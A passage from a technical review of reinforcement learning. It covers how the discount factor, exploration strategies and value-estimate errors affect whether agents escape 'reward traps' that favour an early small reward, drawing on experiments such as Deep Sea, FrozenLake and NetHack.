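Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory consisted of ten random actions. They planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured how much each policy lost in the true environment.

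The loss formed a U shape when plotted against γ. The best γ, averaged over all the problems, rose with the number of trajectories but was still below 0.65 with 50 trajectories. The trend also held within almost every individual problem. Arumugam and colleagues later reproduced the U shape.

Limited computation has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues also tested UCT, a planner that simulates possible futures, on the benchmark problem *RockSample*. UCT had an accurate simulator but could run only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations. An intermediate search depth always gave the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

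A γ of around 0.5, the best value for the random problems, would be a poor choice for a reward trap. In the random problems, nearly every action gives a reward between 0 and 1 and can lead to any of five next states, so an agent that ignores the distant future rarely misses much. In the two-branch example, going right is optimal only when γ is above 0.774, even with a perfect model.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) derives a bound that reflects this difference. Its version of the first term depends on how much state values vary, and on how differently the environment responds where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions. If actions barely affect what happens next, as in some recommender systems, planning over a short horizon loses almost no reward. In a reward trap, a single action can rule out the larger reward,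 so planning over a short horizon can greatly reduce the total reward. The paper also finds support for shorter horizons when the agent observes only part of the state.

A designer can use the data to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues tried three-fold cross-validation, planning in a model built from two thirds of the data and scoring the policy in a model built from the rest. None of the fixed values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 was best at every dataset size, but cross-validation came close to the best of the three at each size. They warn that a model built from a small validation set can look more predictable than the real environment, which makes short-sighted policies score better than they should. Reward traps add a worse problem, because if no trajectory reached the larger reward, the data don't contain it, and no split can show that a higher γ would produce a better policy.

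### A low γ as a regulariser

Many agents learn values directly, without a model. For these agents, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that lowering γ is equivalent to penalising large value estimates. Such a penalty is a *regulariser*, which makes the estimates fit the noise in the data less closely.

The proof needs only a little algebra. When an agent learns the value V(s) of each state by bootstrapping, it corrects V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). For any higher discount factor γ_e, the same error equals

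(γ/γ_e) · [ (γ_e/γ)·r + γ_e·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e−γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the usual error at γ_e, with the rewards scaled up. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, exactly as a penalty on V(s)² would. The factor outside the brackets only changes the learning rate. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 therefore makes the same updates as one that uses γ_e = 0.99 with rewards 10% larger, a learning rate 9% smaller and a pull towards zero of 0.1·V(s).

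Amit and colleagues tested the effect on 1,000 random four-by-four grids, with 0.99 as the true discount factor. When data was scarce, a lower γ gave much more accurate value estimates. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well. Both methods helped most when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, which makes a short record of its movements unrepresentative.

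In a reward trap, the agent rarely visits all states equally often. An agent that usually goes left collects little data from the right branch, so its estimates there are the noisiest, but the penalty has the least effect on rarely visited states. The penalty also shrinks large estimates even when they are correct, such as the value of a state just before a reward of 10.

### Two numerical costs of a high γ

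Suppose a goal gives a reward R and is d steps away, so that heading straight for it yields a return of γᵈR. An agent that first steps away and then back arrives two steps later, and its return is γᵈ⁺²R. The detour reduces the return by a fraction 1 − γ², whatever the distance and the reward.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value lost by wasting two steps | Shared offset if the average reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
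| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.02% | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent chooses the detour if it underestimates the value of the direct route and overestimates the value of the detour by just over 1% each. At γ = 0.999, errors of about 0.1% each are enough. The agent faces a similar choice at the next step, so it can keep taking detours. Without discounting, a detour doesn't reduce the return unless the environment penalizes elapsed time or ends the episode early.

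Raising γ makes the main decision in a reward trap easier to get right. In the two-branch example, raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the value of going right from 6.3 to 9.1. But in a task that allows detours, a higher γ also makes mistakes more likely at each step along the way, so an agent can rank the distant reward above the small early one and still never reach it.

Sometimes looking ahead has this drawback and no benefit. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to propose recipes for solar cells. Each action specifies a complete new recipe, and the reward is its predicted efficiency minus that of the current recipe. Choosing a recipe with predicted efficiency x therefore adds x to the present reward and subtracts x from the next one, which leaves a discounted contribution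 of (1−γ)x. At γ = 0.99, the action values of two recipes differ by only 1% of the difference in their predicted efficiencies. Looking ahead has no benefit here because any recipe can follow any other. Zheng and colleagues used γ = 0 in their main experiments and saw substantially weaker improvement at 0.99 under the settings they tried.

The last column of the table concerns continuing tasks, which have no episodes. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell:

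V(s) = average reward / (1−γ) + relative value of s + remainder

The remainder goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The first part is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best, but the agent still has to learn it.

One example has three states in a loop, with a reward of 3 on one of the three moves and so an average reward of 1 per move. The state values are about 11, 9 and 10 at γ = 0.9, and about 101, 99 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 they would be about 1,001, 999 and 1,000. The gap between the best and worst states stays near 2, while the average value grows about tenfold each time. A neural network whose outputs are off by 1% can tell the states apart at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 its errors are about five times as large as the gap.

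Raising the discount factor mainly slows learning for an agent that stores values in a table. Naik and colleagues compared ordinary learning with learning after subtracting the true average reward, a form of what they call reward centring. Ordinary learning started with much larger errors and took longer, especially at γ = 0.99, but it eventually became just as accurate.

### Raising γ in deep reinforcement learning

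A higher γ also makes returns noisier, because more rewards contribute to them. If each reward carried independent noise with variance σ², the discounted return would have variance σ²/(1−γ²), or about 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999. This matters most for algorithms that adjust the policy directly from observed returns, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) varied γ for PPO agents on *NetHack*, a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns. The agents earned reward by revealing new parts of the map. Each setting had five random seeds and 8 billion steps of training. Returns rose steadily with γ up to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values.

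The agents benefited from a horizon far beyond the usual 100 steps, but only up to a point. Matthews and colleagues name the variance of the return estimates as the likely reason for the collapse. Their experiment can't confirm this, because raising γ also shrinks the differences between actions and makes the values to be learned larger. Their hierarchical agent, in which a controller directs a lower-level policy, beat the best PPO setting even with the controller's γ close to 0.99, so a long horizon was not the only way to get a high score.

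Tessler and Mannor (2020) reported a similar rise and fall in *Reward Tweaking*. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop using TD3, an algorithm that learns action values alongside a policy. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the score was the undiscounted return. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five seeds.

| γ | Effective horizon | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 ± 63 |
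| 0.95 | 20 | 523 ± 66 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 ± 6 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 ± 654 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 ± 369 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 ± 246 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 ± 106 |
| 1 | no limit | 1,474 ± 608 |

In Tessler and Mannor's experiments, TD3 clearly fails only at γ = 1, though they conclude that it fails once γ exceeds 0.99. The score at 0.995 is only 2% lower than at 0.99, well within the spread between seeds. They tested no values between 0.995 and 1, so the decline could start anywhere above 0.995.

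Their explanation for the poor scores at low γ is better supported. They kept γ at 0.97 but trained the agent on a learned substitute reward, whose discounted sum was meant to rank behaviour in the same order as the original undiscounted return. The average score rose from 678 to 2,266, so much of the shortfall at 0.97 seems to come from the discounted objective rather than an inability to learn at that γ.

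In their genetic-algorithm study, Nguyen and colleagues compared PPO with DDQN, a variant of the neural-network version of Q-learning, over the same range of γ. They also tried dividing all rewards by the problem size ("scaled") and, for DDQN, adding a negative constant to every reward ("shifted"). The table shows the running time of the best policy found, relative to problem size, on problems of size 200. Lower is better, and the optimum is 5.61.

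| γ | DDQN, original reward | DDQN, scaled | DDQN, shifted | PPO, original reward | PPO, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 7.49 | 7.12 | 7.89 | 7.55 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 6.82 | 5.72 | 7.81 | 7.41 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 6.32 | 5.81 | 7.61 | 7.17 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 5.76 | 5.90 | 7.62 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.71 | 5.90 | 7.65 | 6.86 |

With the original and scaled rewards, DDQN came close to the optimum once γ was nearly 1, although its training remained fairly unstable. With shifted rewards, it did best at γ = 0.99, possibly because the shift lowers values more as γ rises. In an endless task, subtracting 3 from every reward lowers all values by 300 at γ = 0.99 and by 15,000 at γ = 0.9998. Episodes here are finite, so the drop is smaller, but it still grows with γ.

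Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of trouble in the gradients, the signals that adjust the network's parameters. With shifted rewards on problems of size 100, the gradients were very large at every γ from 0.99 upwards. That range includes the setting that worked best, so large gradients alone can't explain the decline.

PPO gained almost nothing from a higher γ with the original reward. With scaled rewards it improved on problems up to size 200, but at size 300 its result without discounting (8.19) was slightly worse than at γ = 0.9 (8.12). Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the variance of returns. Among episodes of equal length, the variance stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 and grew steeply with episode length at γ = 1. However, variance may not be what limits PPO's performance, because adjusting the PPO parameter that trades variance for bias didn't help, and neither did a modified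 PPO designed for high-variance returns. An automated search over seven PPO settings ended up at γ = 0.986 and found no better policies on the larger problems.

### A case where raising γ changed little

In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) describe what looks like an example of a horizon that is too short. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the predecessor of DDQN, to maintain six machine bearings with one repair crew. The agent receives a penalty of 1 per step for each running bearing, 25 for each repair, and a one-off penalty of between 100 and 10,000 for each failure. Without repairs, the bearings last from 515 to 2,803 steps, and an episode lasts 8,000.

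With γ = 0.99, DQN let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000, and an average of 5.7 at 10,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that the failures lie so far beyond the 100-step horizon that preventing them is worth almost nothing. A longer horizon should help if they are right, but raising γ to 0.999 changed little. The results for the four lower penalties were identical. At 10,000, the average number of failures fell only to 5.3, and the total cost fell from 66,856 to 66,795.

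The researchers call their account "a plausible heuristic explanation rather than a formal proof". They list other possible causes, including the scale of the rewards, the exploration schedule and errors in the network's estimates. In their conclusion, however, they attribute the collapse to the discount horizon without repeating this caution.

Their cost figures give good reason to keep it. A failed bearing no longer costs 1 per step, so neglect saves money. Keeping even the most durable bearing running for a whole episode costs 8,048, which covers 8,000 steps and two repairs. Letting it fail costs 2,803 plus the penalty, or 7,803 when the penalty is 5,000. Neglect saves even more on the other bearings. At the four lower penalties, then, letting every bearing fail is the cheapest schedule even without discounting. Raising γ could not have produced a cheaper one, so those unchanged results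 are not evidence about the effect of the horizon.

At a penalty of 10,000, neglect is a mistake. It costs 67,534 in total, while a planning algorithm that allowed no failures spent 49,176. Neglect is still a mistake when future costs are discounted at 0.99, because the agent can wait to repair until a failure is close. One step before the failure, a repair costs 25 plus at most about 100 in discounted running costs, against a penalty of nearly 10,000. Repairing is already better than permanent neglect almost 600 steps before the failure. DQN's behaviour at this penalty is therefore a learning failure, even at the lower γ.

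Two further results support that diagnosis. PPO, with the same rewards and γ = 0.99, had only 1.2 failures per episode at a cost of 54,780. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the penalty by ten during training, which should more than make up for heavy discounting, DQN still let 4.7 bearings fail.

Exploration is a plausible cause. Early in training, DQN acts at random, and six of its seven possible actions are repairs. Even at the final exploration rate of 5%, random actions repair each bearing about once every 140 steps, so a bearing that would last 2,803 steps without repair almost never fails. The agent loses reward on many unnecessary repairs and seldom receives the failure penalty that would make a well-timed repair worthwhile.

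## How an early reward cuts off exploration

In the bearing task, random repairs kept the agent from seeing the penalty it needed to learn about. The small reward in a reward trap has a similar effect. Once an agent finds that reward, it spends most of its episodes collecting it and is less likely to reach anything further away.

### How the odds change

A purely random agent completes the right branch of the two-branch example once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes on average. But it goes left in half of all episodes, so it nearly always finds the small reward first. Its chance of completing the right branch before ever going left is 1 in 513.

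Once left is the greedy action and ε = 0.1, the agent goes right at the start only 5% of the time. At each of the nine decisions after that, both actions still have an estimate of zero. If the agent breaks such ties at random, its chance of completing the branch is

0.05 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/10,240

Finding the reward of 1 makes the reward of 10 ten times as hard to find. After 5,000 such episodes, there is a 61% chance that the agent has never seen the larger reward.

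A small penalty for each step right makes the odds far worse. Suppose the penalty is 0.01. Going right ten times is still much better than going left, but every failed attempt now teaches the agent that stepping right is slightly worse than turning back, which gives 0. Once turning back is the greedy action at all ten decisions, the agent can reach the end only by picking right by chance every time, which has probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. At a million episodes a second, that would take about four months on average. This can happen with a neural network, which may apply what it learned about the earlier steps to ones the agent has never tried. The odds would not get quite this bad with a table, because the agent learns nothing about the tenth decision until it gets there.

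Tie-breaking also matters because many programs choose the first action on the list when values are equal. An agent with a table of zeros has a 60% chance of completing the branch in its first episode if right is listed first, but only a 0.05¹⁰ chance if left is listed first, even without a penalty.

While the agent still prefers left, exploration also reduces reward. Each episode, the agent loses about 0.5ε by not going left and gains about 0.01ε from the rare times it completes the right branch. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) found the same pattern in a model of a learner choosing between a near and a distant reward. Over 5,000 steps, expected reward had a local maximum at ε = 0 and a higher one at an intermediate ε. A designer who raised ε from zero in small steps would see the results get worse and might give up on exploration.

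### When random exploration is enough

ε-greedy exploration still works in many tasks, and Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a formal account of why. The agent collects most of its data close to its greedy policy, in episodes that differ from it by only a few actions. It doesn't have to find the optimal policy there. Any better policy will do, because the agent can then explore around that one.

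The two-branch example has no intermediate reward on the right branch. If the second step right gave a reward of 2, the agent would find that reward once in 40 episodes. After learning to take those two steps, it would complete the other eight by chance about once in 284 episodes.

Dann and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the *myopic exploration gap*. Let π be the current greedy policy and π′ some alternative. Let c be the smallest number for which the exploring agent takes every action in every state at least 1/c times as often as π and π′ do. For a table of values, the gap is

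α = the largest value, over all π′, of (V(π′) − V(π)) / √c

where V is the expected return from the start, scaled so that no episode pays more than 1. The agent keeps using policies with gap α or more for at most about H²d/α² episodes. Here H is the length of an episode and d measures how hard the values are to learn. In the worst case, c is (A/ε)ᴴ for A actions. For the two-branch example with costs, that is 20¹⁰, the same ten trillion as before.

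In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks based on Atari games, Procgen levels and small gridworlds. For each task, they worked out the action values of a policy that acts uniformly at random, then checked whether always taking the highest-valued action would be optimal. This was optimal in 104 tasks, and PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those. PPO did so in only 15 of the other 51.

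The two-branch example belongs with the 51 because random play favours the wrong branch. Under random play, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 10/512, or about 0.02. The later reward would have to exceed 512 for random play to favour the right branch. Laidlaw and colleagues measure difficulty by how many steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before random play from there on identifies the best action. They call this the "effective horizon", but it is different from 1/(1−γ). In the two-branch example, the search has to cover seven steps. After seven steps right, random play is worth 10/8 = 1.25, just above the 1 for going left.

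### Deep Sea

The standard test of this problem is *Deep Sea*, one of the small diagnostic tasks in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019). The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N×N grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. The episode ends at the bottom row, after N steps. Each step right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and steps left carry none. An agent that goes right at every step receives an extra reward of 1.

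The agent has two actions, and the one that moves it right varies from square to square. The assignment is random but stays fixed throughout training, so an agent can't succeed just because its program defaults to the first action on the list.

An agent that always goes left avoids a total penalty of only 0.01 but gives up a reward of 1. Until an agent first reaches the reward, the penalty is its only feedback, and it discourages the moves that lead there. Even an agent that ignores the penalty and acts at random succeeds with probability only 2⁻ᴺ per episode.

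Always going left is worth 0 at any discount factor. The value of always going right is

γᴺ⁻¹ − (0.01/N)(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹)

| N | Random play succeeds once in | Always right, γ = 0.99 | Always right, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 episodes | 0.904 | 0.381 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.817 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.739 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.603 | 0.0037 |

Going right is therefore optimal at every size in the table, even at γ = 0.9. For N = 50, going left becomes better only when γ falls below about 0.877. An agent that ends up going left at γ = 0.99 has clearly failed to learn the optimal policy. The same is true by definition at γ = 0.9 and N = 50, but there going right is better by only 0.0037, so errors in the value estimates could hide the difference even after the agent had found the reward on the right.

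Osband and colleagues ran three agents for 10,000 episodes at problem sizes N from 10 to 50. DQN explores by taking random actions. A2C adjusts a policy directly, using value estimates. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode. The score was the share of runs in which the average regret dropped below 0.9 in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time rose steadily with N rather than exponentially.

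### A slippery lake and a hallway

Deep Sea has a small penalty but no early reward. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match to a reward trap. They modified *FrozenLake*, a practice environment in which the agent crosses an 8×8 grid of ice and often slides in a direction it didn't choose. One goal, at least five moves from the start, gives a reward of 0.25, and another in the far corner, at least 14 moves away, gives a reward of 1. Reaching either goal or falling into a hole ends the episode.

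The agents used Q-learning for 2 million steps, with γ = 0.99 and all Q-values starting at zero. ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.01, over either the first million steps or all 2 million. The longer schedule gives about twice as many random actions. Lee, Kim and colleagues counted a run as trapped if its final greedy policy reached the small goal more often than the large one in 1,000 test episodes.

Six of 32 runs (18.8%) got trapped with the faster schedule, and none did with the slower one. If the schedule made no difference, a gap that large would occur about one time in 40.

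The trapped runs were very probably learning failures, because the large goal is very probably still the better choice at γ = 0.99. No policy can get more than 0.25 × 0.99⁴ = 0.24 from the small goal. The large goal would be worth 0.88 without slipping, but slipping lowers that because the agent takes longer and sometimes falls into a hole. On the standard map, which has only the far goal, the best group of agents reached it in 59% of episodes. At that success rate, the large goal is still worth more if successful crossings average no more than about 90 steps. The absence of trapped runs under the slower schedule is only indirect evidence of learning failure, since a run that reached neither goal would also count as not trapped.

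The experiment mainly tested "reward inflation", which multiplies rewards by a factor that grows during training, to give recent experience more weight. In this environment, it made trapping much more common.

| Inflation per 100,000 steps | Trapped runs out of 32, faster decay of ε | Trapped runs out of 32, slower decay of ε |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 |
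| 50% | 30 | 19 |
| 100% | 32 | 31 |

The jump between 10% and 50% makes sense because older rewards lose relative value much faster at 50%. At 100% inflation, a new reward of 0.25 counts as much as a reward of 1 collected 200,000 steps earlier. The same loss of relative value takes about 340,000 steps at 50% and about 1.45 million at 10%, which is most of the training run. At the higher rates, an agent that goes a few hundred thousand steps without reaching the far goal can therefore come to value the near one more, even if it previously valued the far one more.

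The *Hallway* task in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) has the same layout with continuous movement. A small sphere starts at one end of a long, narrow room. A goal near the start gives a reward of at most 0.1, and one at the far end gives 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that explores by keeping its actions partly random, found the near goal and stayed there.

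The researchers' method, DEEP, also found the near goal first but then moved on to the far one. DEEP uses SAC to learn the task and adds a second policy that only looks for novelty. The task policy trains only on the task reward, so its move to the far goal suggests that the far goal was also better under the discounted objective. SAC on its own lacked data from the other end of the room.

### Starting with estimates that are too high

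An agent that stores its value estimates in a table can avoid many traps if those estimates start too high. Suppose every entry in the two-branch example starts at 10, with γ = 0.95, a learning rate of 1 and no random actions except to break ties. The first time the agent goes left, the entry for left drops to 1. The entry for right never drops below 6.3, so the agent doesn't go left again. If it leaves the right branch before the large reward, the entry for that exit drops to 0, and it doesn't take that exit again. There are only ten ways to miss the large reward, so the agent reaches it by its eleventh episode.

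The initial values have to be high enough to make the untried branch look better than the early reward, so the designer needs some idea of how large the early reward is. They don't have to be as high as the largest reward. Here 1.6 is enough, because 1.6 × 0.95⁹ is just above 1.

In Jueng's gridworld, agents with ε = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 all learned the best route to the goal within 600 episodes when the pits were set to −10, but some runs failed when the pits were set to +5. The initial table of zeros probably explains the difference. Every move earns a negative reward, so zero is an optimistic estimate, and an action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't. In the failed runs, the entries leading to a pit rose above zero, so the untried actions no longer looked attractive.

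Optimism can also guarantee a limit on the number of steps an agent needs. Laidlaw and colleagues cite such a bound for R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes the best about every action it hasn't tried enough. In a deterministic task with S states, A actions and episodes of length T, R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps. A 50×50 Deep Sea has 1,275 reachable squares, two actions and 50-step episodes, so the bound is 127,500 steps, or 2,550 episodes.

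The same bound is of little use in a task with tens of millions of states. High initial values also tend not to last in a neural network, because training on the states the agent has visited changes the estimates for those it hasn't. And an optimistic agent tries everything, including actions it can't undo, so it would fall into the kind of permanent trap that Kosoy describes.

### Bonuses for novelty

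Deep reinforcement learning usually replaces high initial values with a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A common choice is β/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to the state and β sets the size of the bonus. When states rarely repeat exactly, a *pseudo-count* replaces N and also rises when the agent visits similar states.

In a reward trap, the bonus has to outweigh the early reward. At γ = 0.95, ten new steps along the right branch give a total discounted bonus of about 8β. If β is below about 0.125, that total is less than the reward of 1 for going left, so even an agent that could foresee every bonus would go left.

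Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that, for most agents, a reward bonus raises an action's value only after the agent has taken it. The bonus encourages the agent to repeat the action, but whether the agent first tries it still depends on chance.

Novelty bonuses can work very well when the early reward is small. Malegaonkar and colleagues, whose agents stopped exploring once each misstep carried a penalty of 1/128, tried two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. With either one, two of the network designs recovered to success rates of 55% to 60%, about the same as without the penalty. Per step, the E3B bonus was 2.6 times the penalty and the NovelD bonus only 0.3 times, yet one design did equally well with both.

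The agents without a bonus still chose their actions very randomly, but only within the safe squares, so more of this randomness would not have helped them find the path.

Whitney and colleagues identify two drawbacks of exploration bonuses. First, while the bonus lasts, the agent maximises the wrong reward, so it may keep exploring after it has found the best behaviour. Second, the bonus shrinks with every visit to a state, faster than the policy adapts, so an agent can spend a whole episode in the state that was most novel at the start. Adding a bonus to SAC made it much worse on two of four standard control tasks and no better on the other two. On harder versions with sparse rewards, the bonus helped on two and hurt on two.

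DEEP avoids the first problem by keeping the two goals apart. One policy learns only from the task reward and the other only from the bonus, and the agent chooses actions that are reasonably likely under both. DEEP did at least as well as plain SAC on all eight tasks. But if the task policy puts almost all its probability on actions that lead to the early reward, the agent will rarely choose anything else, however novel. Whitney and colleagues therefore recommend pairing DEEP with algorithms that keep the task policy varied, as SAC does. They also built a version of Hallway with one very small goal close to the start, where SAC's random movements found the goal sooner than DEEP did.

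Wahab and colleagues address the problem of the first visit. Their method starts with several fixed random networks, fᵢ, and trains a second network to match each one. It does this by bootstrapping, with the artificial reward

rᵢ = fᵢ(s, a) − γ fᵢ(s′, a′)

In the discounted sum of these rewards, every term cancels except the first, fᵢ(s, a). The correct answer is therefore known, and the bonus is the largest error across the networks. An untried action can have a large error from the start. Because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next step, the bonus at a fork can stay high while the states further along are still unfamiliar. The agent adds the bonus when it chooses an action and does not change the task reward. The method beat Bootstrapped DQN and two reward-bonus methods on several classic exploration tasks, but used about twice as much computation per step as DDQN.

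Some tests of novelty remove the task reward. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does this to measure how much of a 50×50 Deep Sea grid an agent covers within 500,000 steps. This isolates the ability to find new states, but an agent that covers the whole grid in such a test could still settle for an early reward when there is one.

### Committing to a guess for a whole episode

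ε-greedy exploration makes a fresh random choice at every step, so a long detour needs a long run of luck. *Randomised value functions* make one random choice per episode. The agent keeps many different estimates of the action values, picks one at the start and follows it to the end. If that estimate overrates the right branch, the agent keeps going right, and the ten choices no longer depend on ten separate strokes of luck.

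The estimates have to disagree about places the agent has never been. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compared several ways of producing this disagreement on Deep Sea, with γ = 0.99. A group of networks that differed only in their initial parameters did about as well as ordinary DQN, and so did a network that randomly switched off some of its units. Adding a fixed random network, called a *prior function*, to each member of the group improved the group's performance. Training can't change the prior function, so the estimates still differ wherever there is no data to correct them.

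Only the group with prior functions and the *epinet*, a small add-on network with a built-in prior function, consistently solved the large grids. The epinet did about as well as the group with far less computation.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that this took Bootstrapped DQN, with 20 networks and 20 prior functions, about 5,210 episodes on a 20×20 Deep Sea. Random play would need about a million episodes for a single success. The paper also reports a test of its own method with the prior removed. Early episodes in that test contained only rewards of zero, and resampling those zeros gave the agent no reason to try anything new.

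In a trap, the scale of the prior also matters. The prior functions in the 2023 comparison were scaled to a variance of 1. If the early reward were 100 and the later one 1,000, random guesses of that size would almost never make the untried branch look better. Wahab and colleagues write that Bootstrapped DQN also requires rebuilding the whole algorithm around a large group of networks. They suggest that this kind of inconvenience is one reason most researchers still use ε-greedy exploration.

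In small tasks, an agent can do something similar with explicit models. Posterior sampling draws one plausible model of the environment per episode and follows the best plan for it. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) proposes exploring according to how much an action might improve on the current plan. In a tabular Deep Sea, this method matched or beat posterior sampling at every size tested.

Repeating a random action for a random number of steps also makes exploration consistent, and it takes much less computation. If an agent with ε = 0.1 repeated each random action between 1 and 20 times, with all lengths equally likely, it would complete the right branch about once in 36 episodes. This works because the right branch needs the same action ten times. It doesn't help in Deep Sea, where the action that moves the agent right changes from square to square.

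### Rewarding new behaviour and returning to old states

*Novelty search* compares whole policies instead of single states. It summarises what each policy does, for example by where it ends up, and favours policies whose summaries differ from those of earlier ones. In its pure form it ignores the task reward, so an early reward doesn't affect which policies it favours. Later versions combine novelty with reward.

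Whether this helps depends on how each attempt is summarized. If the summary is the final position, leaving the right branch after three steps counts as different from leaving after two, so the search favors attempts that go further each time. If the summary is the total reward, every failed attempt on the right branch looks the same.

In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) tested a version that compares the distributions of these summaries. They used two tasks in which the agent loses reward at each step according to its distance from a goal, and a barrier blocks the direct route. Heading straight for the goal reduces this penalty at first but leaves the agent stuck at the barrier. One task used a simple moving point and the other a four-legged robot that also had to learn to walk. Across five seeds, only this method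 reached the goal in both tasks. An earlier method that combined novelty with reward and one that explored by adding noise to the network's parameters did not.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019 for games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In the two-branch example, an agent that always returned to its furthest point on the right branch and then acted randomly would need about 11 attempts on average, while random play from the start would need 1,024 episodes. The early reward doesn't interfere because the agent no longer has to pass the fork each time.

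The method depends on the agent being able to return to an earlier state. In a simulator, the program can restore a saved state. Where that isn't possible, the agent has to retrace its steps, and on slippery ice the same moves can take it to a different square.

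## How errors in value estimates keep the agent at the early reward

An agent can complete the right branch of the two-branch example, collect the reward of 10, and still go left again in the next episode. The larger reward changes its choice only once the estimated value of going right at the start rises above that of going left. Several kinds of error can delay or prevent this change.

### One step back per trip

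A Q-learning agent has γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and, for simplicity, a learning rate of 1. Its Q-values started at zero, and it has already found the reward of 1 when it completes the right branch by luck. The table below shows its estimates after further trips.

| Completed trips | Right at the 10th decision | Right at the 9th | Right at the 8th | Right at the start | Left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
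| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 1 |

Bootstrapping moves the reward's value back one decision per trip, so it reaches the fork last. After nine trips the agent has collected 90 points on the right branch, but its estimate for going right at the start is still zero.

Later trips need less luck, because right is already the greedy action near the end of the branch. The first completed trip takes 10,240 episodes on average. The next update takes 5,120, the one after that 2,560, and so on down to 20 for the fork itself. These later updates take 10,220 episodes in total, so bringing the value back to the fork takes almost as long as finding the reward.

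A smaller learning rate, α, slows this further. After n completed trips, the estimate for going right at the start is 6.3 times the probability of at least ten successes in n independent trials, each with success probability α. At α = 0.1, counting only completed trips, the agent has to collect the larger reward 71 times before its estimate for going right exceeds its estimate for going left. In Jueng's gridworld with the default rewards, agents with learning rates of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 all found the best route within 600 episodes, but the agent with the lowest rate took visibly longer.

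*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for delayed rewards in general, the number of one-step updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay. In the two-branch example, the number of episodes also grows exponentially, but the number of completed trips grows only roughly in proportion to the length of the branch.

### Longer returns

An agent can speed this up by using several real rewards in each update before it falls back on an estimate. The *n-step return* is

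r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

With n = 5 and a learning rate of 1, the value reaches the fork on the second completed trip instead of the tenth. With n = 10, it reaches the fork on the first. At a learning rate of 0.1, increasing n from 1 to 10 means the agent needs 2 trips instead of 71 before its value estimate for going right exceeds its estimate for going left.

A *λ-return* blends all these lengths. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, write it as

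G = r + γ[(1−λ)V(s′) + λG′]

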